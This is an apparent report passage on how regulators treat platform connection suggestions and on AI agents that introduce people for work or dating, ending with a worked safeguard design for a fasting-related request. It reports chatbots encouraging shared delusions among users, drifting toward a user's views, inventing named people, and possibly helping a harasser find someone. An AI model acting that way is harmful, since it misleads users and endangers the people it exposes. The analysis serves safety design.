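A regulator can set rules for a whole industry without waiting for a victim to sue. The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to reduce the risk of illegal activity, including grooming. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, explains in a code of practice how they can do this. The code's measures on network expansion prompts, which are suggestions to connect with another user, took effect on 17 March 2025.

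They apply to services of any size with a high risk of grooming, and to services with more than 7 million monthly UK users if the risk is at least medium. By default, these services should not show such prompts to children or include children in prompts shown to other users. They should also hide children's lists of connections and block direct messages from people the child isn't connected to. The table compares the rules on suggestions with New Mexico's.

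| Suggested connection | New Mexico's order | Ofcom's code |
|---|---|---|
| A minor's account, shown to an unconnected adult | Prohibited | Off by default |
| An adult's account, shown to a minor | Not expressly prohibited | Off by default |
| A minor's account, shown to another minor | Prohibited if the account is private | Off by default |
| An adult's account, shown to another adult | Not covered | Not covered |

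Ofcom's approach closes the gap in New Mexico's order, but it also stops a platform from suggesting classmates to each other. A child can turn the default off, and the platform should then explain the risks. In New Mexico, turning it off would need a parent's consent, and a parent could not permit Meta to recommend a child's account to unconnected adults.

The code applies only where a service already has a way to tell which users are children. Companies can choose other methods if they can show that these meet their legal duties. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom has fined companies under the Act for other failures, such as inadequate age checks on pornography sites, but it does not seem to have announced any fine over network expansion prompts.

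In the 5Rights test, Instagram suggested adults to fictional teenagers. The results were published the month after the measures took effect, which may give Ofcom a reason to investigate. Ofcom would need to establish when and where the test took place, and whether the teenagers' default settings were still on.

### The EU's guidelines

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms open to children to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on what this means. The Commission uses these non-binding guidelines to judge whether a platform complies, and it can fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

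The guidelines recommend private accounts by default and say that nobody should be able to add a child to a group without the child's explicit consent. They also say that contact suggestions for children should favour people whose identity the platform has verified, people connected to the child's network, and people of a similar age.

This is more flexible than Ofcom's default and would keep many useful suggestions. But "connected to the child's network" is a weak protection, because a groomer can meet it once a few of the child's schoolmates have accepted him. Verifying his identity would make him easier to prosecute but would not stop him from contacting children.

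The Commission had already opened an investigation of Facebook and Instagram in May 2024. Among other things, it is examining whether the default privacy settings in Meta's recommendation systems adequately protect minors.

### Suggestions among extremists and fraudsters

There seems to be no rule like Ofcom's default for suggestions among adults. Ofcom asks some services to collect safety data when they test changes to their recommendation systems, but that measure covers content ranking, not friend suggestions.

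The closest European provision is in the Digital Services Act. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess how their services, including their recommendation systems, contribute to risks such as the spread of illegal content. They must then reduce those risks, for instance by adapting their algorithms. The Act's definition of a recommendation system seems broad enough to include suggested accounts and groups. Regulators could therefore ask Facebook how often it suggests one stolen-card group to members of another, and what it has done to address this.

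This duty is much harder to enforce than a ban on particular pairs, because the platform chooses its own measures and the law sets no limit on harmful suggestions. But a simple ban would be hard to write. A platform can check a date of birth, at least in principle, but people disagree about who is an extremist, and adults generally have a right to associate with others who share their views. Fraud groups raise fewer of these problems, so a regulator could require platforms to check the likely successors of closed fraud groups before suggesting them.

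## AI agents that introduce people to each other

On a social platform, users choose from a row of suggested profiles. A newer kind of service talks with the user, picks one person and arranges a meeting. These services use AI agents, which are language-model programs that can carry out tasks such as searching a contact list or sending a message. By December 2026, the dating industry was going through an "AI shakeup", according to Marketplace's *Can AI help people find love?* (2026). Professionals use similar services to find investors, customers and jobs.

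### Introductions for work

Boardy is an AI agent for founders, investors and other businesspeople, who can reach it through WhatsApp, LinkedIn, ChatGPT or Claude. A user describes the person they need. Once both people opt in, the agent introduces them and books the meeting, according to Boardy's *Warm intros to investors, customers, talent and jobs*.

Solanasis (2026), a consulting firm considering Boardy, summarised the service's terms in March 2026. New users had to talk to the AI by phone, which also added them to the pool of people it could match. Boardy shared email addresses and phone numbers only after both people agreed, but potential matches could see someone's public LinkedIn information before that. Staff could read users' conversations, partly to prevent abuse. If the summary is right, requiring both people to agree protects their contact details but not their identities. That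 may not matter to an investor, but it would to someone like Flora, whose harasser learned her real name from a Facebook suggestion.

Happenstance searches for people the user already knows or could reach through someone else. Users connect accounts such as Gmail, Google Calendar and LinkedIn, then ask questions like "Who can introduce me to someone at Stripe?" The software estimates how well people know each other from who emailed whom and when, without reading the messages. Feng (2026), who works for the company, reports in *About Happenstance* that more than 500,000 people use it.

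On Happenstance, two users who become friends can search each other's contacts, and members of a group can search the contacts of everyone in it. The largest groups make over 380,000 people searchable. Many of those people have presumably never used Happenstance and appear in searches because they once emailed a member.

This is much like uploading an address book to Facebook. If the psychiatrist whose patients appeared in each other's friend suggestions connected her email account and joined a group, other members might find her patients among her contacts. Her public profile would also name some of the people she knows unless she turned that off. An outside auditor tested the company's security controls between June and September 2026 and noted no exceptions, but whom members should be able to find is a separate question from security.

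Happenstance's advice on introductions is more careful. *The double opt-in intro* (Feng, 2026) recommends a procedure that the investor Fred Wilson described in 2009. The person who wants the introduction writes a short paragraph about themselves. The introducer sends it privately to the other person, adds an honest opinion, and connects the two only after a written yes. A week of silence counts as a no, and the introducer does not ask again.

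In an example in Happenstance's *For communities*, the software finds a mutual contact and drafts a message asking for an introduction, but the contact decides whether to make it. The contact may know something about the user that email records would not show, such as a reputation for harassing colleagues.

Other tools search for people the user doesn't know. Juicebox lets recruiters describe a candidate in ordinary language and searches over 800 million profiles from more than 30 sources, according to *The best AI people search tools in 2026* (2026), a comparison by its competitor Happenstance. Presumably few of the people profiled asked to be included.

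### Dating apps with an AI matchmaker

*AI Dating App* (Song, 2026) describes Known, a San Francisco dating service that learns about its users in 30-minute voice interviews. *AI wants to be your wingman* (Axios, 2026) reports that the service has no profiles and no chat between users, who pay $15 to secure a date. Co-founder Celeste Amadon wants Known to feel like an introduction from a friend who understands the user very well but also "knows everybody in your city". But a friend who introduces two people has usually seen how each treats others, while an interview only captures how they describe themselves.

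Sitch also keeps users' conversations with its matchmaker private. When it finds a possible match, it sends photos, some background and a reason the two might suit each other. If both agree to meet, it opens a group chat. The company screens applicants and checks selfies. According to a later listing by Sitch, staff also review every profile. A selfie check can confirm that a man looks like his photos without revealing that a former partner has a restraining order against him.

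According to Futurism, Sitch users can question the AI about the other person before deciding, and it answers on that person's behalf. Much of its information comes from what that person chose to tell it. Someone who lies to the AI could therefore get a favorable description from a source that appears neutral.

Amata books a table for the date in what it calls a safe, central location and later asks each user how it went. Its founder, Ludovic Huraux, told DatingNews that these conversations help the company identify bad behaviour quickly and suspend accounts. A ranking that counts only interactions could score a frightening evening followed by 50 angry messages as a success. Amata's method still depends on people reporting what happened, and someone who was drugged or threatened may not want to discuss it with an app.

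Ditto, which matches students, uses AI to simulate conversations between possible couples, according to KTVU's *UC Berkeley dropouts launch dating service to 'kill Tinder with AI'*. It then sends them a time and place to meet. One student told Daily Nexus that she liked that only her matches received her information. That is an advantage over a public profile, but her photos apparently reach a match before she has approved that person.

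The dating company Bumble announced an assistant called Bee in March 2026. Bee learns about users' values and relationship goals in private chats and then tells two people why they might be a good match, according to The Next Web (2026). Bumble planned to introduce Bee in some markets starting in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union.

Users who agree to be introduced to people have not necessarily agreed to let an AI agent use their conversations. When Bumble added AI-written opening messages to its friendship section in 2023, it showed users a pop-up that kept returning until they tapped "Okay", according to the digital rights group EFF. If Bumble asked for access to private chats in the same way, many users would probably agree just to get rid of the pop-up.

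### Agents that deal with other agents

An agent may also approach someone else's agent. Alistair Croll organised Envoi, a virtual conference for AI agents, and planned to launch it at the Canadian event Startupfest in July 2026. Nichols (2026), in *Q&A*, introduced it as "Moltbook, but a conference", referring to a social network for AI agents. If such agents also arranged meetings for their owners, they could introduce two people because of a conversation that neither person had seen.

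Splitting the work between companies can also leave one of them without the information needed to spot a problem. Claude and ChatGPT can search a user's Happenstance network while working on something else. Suppose a man tells his assistant that a woman has blocked him everywhere and then asks which of his contacts knows her. The assistant has the information about the blocking, but Happenstance may receive only an ordinary question about a mutual contact, which gives it little reason to refuse if the assistant doesn't.

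### Whom language models choose

Researchers have mostly studied how models recommend well-known people, especially academics, rather than private individuals. According to *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026), Barolo and colleagues (2025) found that language models asked for leading physicists favoured senior, highly cited ones. An agent with the same tendency would send many people to the same few contacts. In an extremist movement, it would be more likely to find a famous propagandist than an unknown sympathiser in the next town.

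These models also give different answers when asked the same question again. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025), an audit of gender, race and country disparities, asked models to name 50 real scholars in a field and a famous work by each. It repeated every request at three times of day to allow for this variation. An introduction agent usually proposes one person at a time, so a user can't tell from a single answer whether the agent favours some kinds of people. Auditors would have to repeat a request many times while varying one detail, such as the user's age.

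*Who Gets Named* (2026) used 120 prompts to study which individuals models name when they can consult sources. The kind of source a model cited was predictive of whether it named someone. People on a roster of names accounted for only 0.5% of the naming. This suggests that auditors can't rely on a list of people they expect an agent to recommend. A list of known extremists, for example, might miss nearly everyone an agent sends people to.

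Models may also invent people. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) asked models to list researchers' co-authors. Some answers advised checking an academic database, while one gave five "hypothetical" names and told the user to verify them. An invented name could belong to a real person unconnected to the request, which would be serious if the user had asked who sells drugs locally. A service that can only suggest its own members avoids this error.

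Other researchers have used language models to build whole social networks. In *LLMs generate structurally realistic social networks but overestimate political homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) gave models descriptions of fictional people and had them decide who would be friends. The resulting networks resembled real ones in density and clustering, but the models linked people with the same politics much more than happens in real life. In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) let model-driven agents choose links. The agents tended to connect with friends of friends (triadic closure) and with agents similar to themselves (homophily).

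A language model that replaces a friend-suggestion algorithm may therefore also tend to form close clusters. Unlike most of the evidence on platforms, these experiments tested the models' own choices. But the people were simulated, and a model might choose differently when asked whom a real user should meet than when asked to guess who is friends with whom.

### Chatbots and communities with shared delusions

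In 2025 some ChatGPT users came to believe they had awakened a conscious being in the chatbot. Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) describes many such cases, based largely on Reddit posts. Users shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar personality in other people's chatbots, and many posts used the same spiral imagery. Some users started forums or websites to spread the ideas. Lopez argues that the chatbots encouraged much of this.

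These chatbots gave people in separate conversations similar beliefs and a reason to publish them. The users could then find each other on Reddit, although the chatbots did not choose the members or put them in touch. A chatbot can therefore help a community form without an introduction feature.

The posts are weaker evidence of how many people held these beliefs, because Lopez was looking for striking cases. Chatbots also wrote many of the posts, so similar wording does not show that the users thought alike. Some users may have been interested in mysticism long before they tried ChatGPT.

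If an agent assembled a violent group by introducing members one pair at a time, outsiders would find it much harder to discover than a Reddit forum. The researchers who mapped ISIS supporters could look through friends lists, and the Stanford team could view a seller's account and see whom Instagram suggested next. Private introductions leave neither kind of evidence. The concern that agents will assemble such groups is therefore inferred mainly from what suggestions have done on social platforms, but a lack of public cases would be weak evidence that agents aren't doing this.

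### How an agent differs from a list of suggestions

Unlike Facebook's suggestions, an AI agent could have asked Flora's harasser why he wanted to find her. It might already have read that she had stopped answering his messages, and it could then have refused to help him. An agent can also tell people why it matched them, whereas Kashmir Hill never managed to learn why Facebook had suggested her great-aunt. But a language model's explanation may be plausible without being the real reason, so the service should record which information the agent used.

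AI agents can make unusual matches more easily when they draw on private conversations. A gay teenager in a small town may tell a chatbot something he has never posted, searched for or told a friend, and an agent could use it to find him a support group. A man with a sexual interest in children may be just as open, or may describe the interest in harmless terms. An agent could match two such men before either had revealed the interest by following accounts or commenting on photos.

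An introduction also implies a recommendation. Feng thinks the introducer's own opinion is the part of the message that matters, and an agent can write a warm, personal opinion about someone after half an hour of contact. Hinge, another dating app, has begun highlighting users it considers consistent and thoughtful, according to UMSU. A full-time romance scammer could meet both criteria and be highlighted too.

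Separate introductions can also assemble a harmful community without anyone noticing. Eleven introductions are enough to connect 12 people, because each new member needs to meet only one existing member. If a service makes a million introductions a month and these 11 are spread over six months, they are 11 out of 6 million, each in a different conversation. An agent that considers each pair separately would miss the pattern, as Facebook did when it examined Stop the Steal groups one at a time, and the agent would have even less evidence in each case than Facebook had.

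### An example: finding other people who fast

Suppose Tess asks an agent to find others who go several days without food, on a service where two million users have agreed to receive introductions. Some people fast this way for religious reasons or because they think it is healthy. Others have an eating disorder and want friends who will encourage them to keep starving themselves. Most of the reasons for the checks below come from social platforms, so their value for agents is an inference unless a test on language models is mentioned.

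The service should consider age first. An eligibility rule can exclude any match between a minor and an adult they aren't already connected to before the agent considers what Tess wants. Omegle could have applied such a rule before opening a chat. For an interest as risky as this one, the service could exclude minors altogether.

This check fails if the service has the wrong age for a user, as Meta often did. An agent has some extra clues, such as a supposed adult mentioning homework, but an adult posing as a 15-year-old can mention it too.

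Next, the agent should ask Tess what she hopes to get from meeting these people, though asking will do little by itself. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 such requests are harmful, and users lie about their reasons in 40 of those 50. Refusing the other ten reduces the harmful share only from 5% to about 4%. Chatbots may also make lying easier. ABC News' *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026) describes how people already use them to help with what to say in dating.

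Earlier conversations may be more informative. If Tess wrote last month that she hides food from her family, the agent could decline the introduction and suggest a support service. But she may be recovering and looking for people who understand, in which case a refusal would cut her off from them. The agent's replies may also have shifted toward her view of fasting over weeks of friendly conversation. Lopez's observations of real chatbots suggest this can happen, although they aren't a controlled test. A second model that reads only the request and the relevant facts might assess the request more objectively, but this would need to be tested.

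If the agent looks for the person whose messages most resemble Tess's, it may find the member who is as ill as she is. The network experiments give some direct evidence that language models favour similar people, though that evidence concerns politics, not illness. It would be safer to tell the agent to look for someone who fasts for the reason Tess gave and, if she wants support in recovery, to look only for groups run by a qualified person.

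Suppose the agent picks a member called Jo. If this were a business introduction, the agent would send Jo a paragraph about Tess under Feng's procedure. But in this case, even Tess's name and a mention of fasting could reveal something about her health, so the agent should tell Jo and Tess less about each other at first.

| Stage | What Tess learns | What Jo learns |
|---|---|---|
| Tess makes the request | The agent may not find anyone | Nothing |
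| The agent asks Jo | Nothing | Someone wants to discuss fasting, and why |
| Jo is interested | A description Jo has approved | A description Tess has approved |
| Both agree | Jo's first name, in a chat inside the service | Tess's first name, in the same chat |
| Both want to continue | Any contact details Jo chooses to give | Any contact details Tess chooses to give |

If Jo says no, the agent should give Tess the same answer it would give if it had found nobody. Otherwise, in a small town, she might guess who refused. The agent also shouldn't ask Jo about fasting because of a private chat that Jo never agreed to have used for matching. The question alone would reveal that the service had detected the topic, and a partner might see the question on Jo's phone.

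Asking for consent doesn't protect people if Tess is lying, or if Tess and the other member both want to harm themselves and agree enthusiastically. It can also fail because an agent can ask so many people. A human introducer who keeps bothering people will lose their goodwill, but an agent could ask 200 members in a minute, and if 5% said yes, Tess would have ten introductions. The service could cap these requests, for example at one unanswered request at a time, though it might drop the cap if growth slows, as Facebook did with group invitations.

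When the agent introduces them, it should separate what the service has checked from what Tess has told it. "Tess says she fasts for religious reasons" is more honest than "Tess is a thoughtful person you can trust". People may well treat an agent's praise as a reference, as they already do with having friends in common.

After introducing Tess and Jo, the service should record the introduction, its purpose and the information it used. It should ask each of them separately how things went, perhaps after a week and again after three months. Amata already does something similar after dates, but the evidence that this works is its founder's claim. If Tess and Jo have started competing to eat less, both may say the introduction was wonderful. Their families would be more likely to notice the harm, so the service also needs a way for outsiders to report a problem.

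If the service recorded each pair of people the agent introduced, it could detect when separate introductions had produced a cluster of a dozen people. A human reviewer could then examine the cluster before the agent introduced anyone else, although harmless support groups would trigger the same review. The record would also be dangerous, because it would show who asked to meet others with a sensitive interest. Storing only the pairs and a broad category, without the conversations, would reduce the damage from a leak but make the reviewer's job harder.

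The service would also lose track of the group once Tess and Jo moved to a messaging app and started inviting friends. If the group then grew mainly through invitations, as the Stop the Steal groups did, the record would include the first few introductions but not most of the members.
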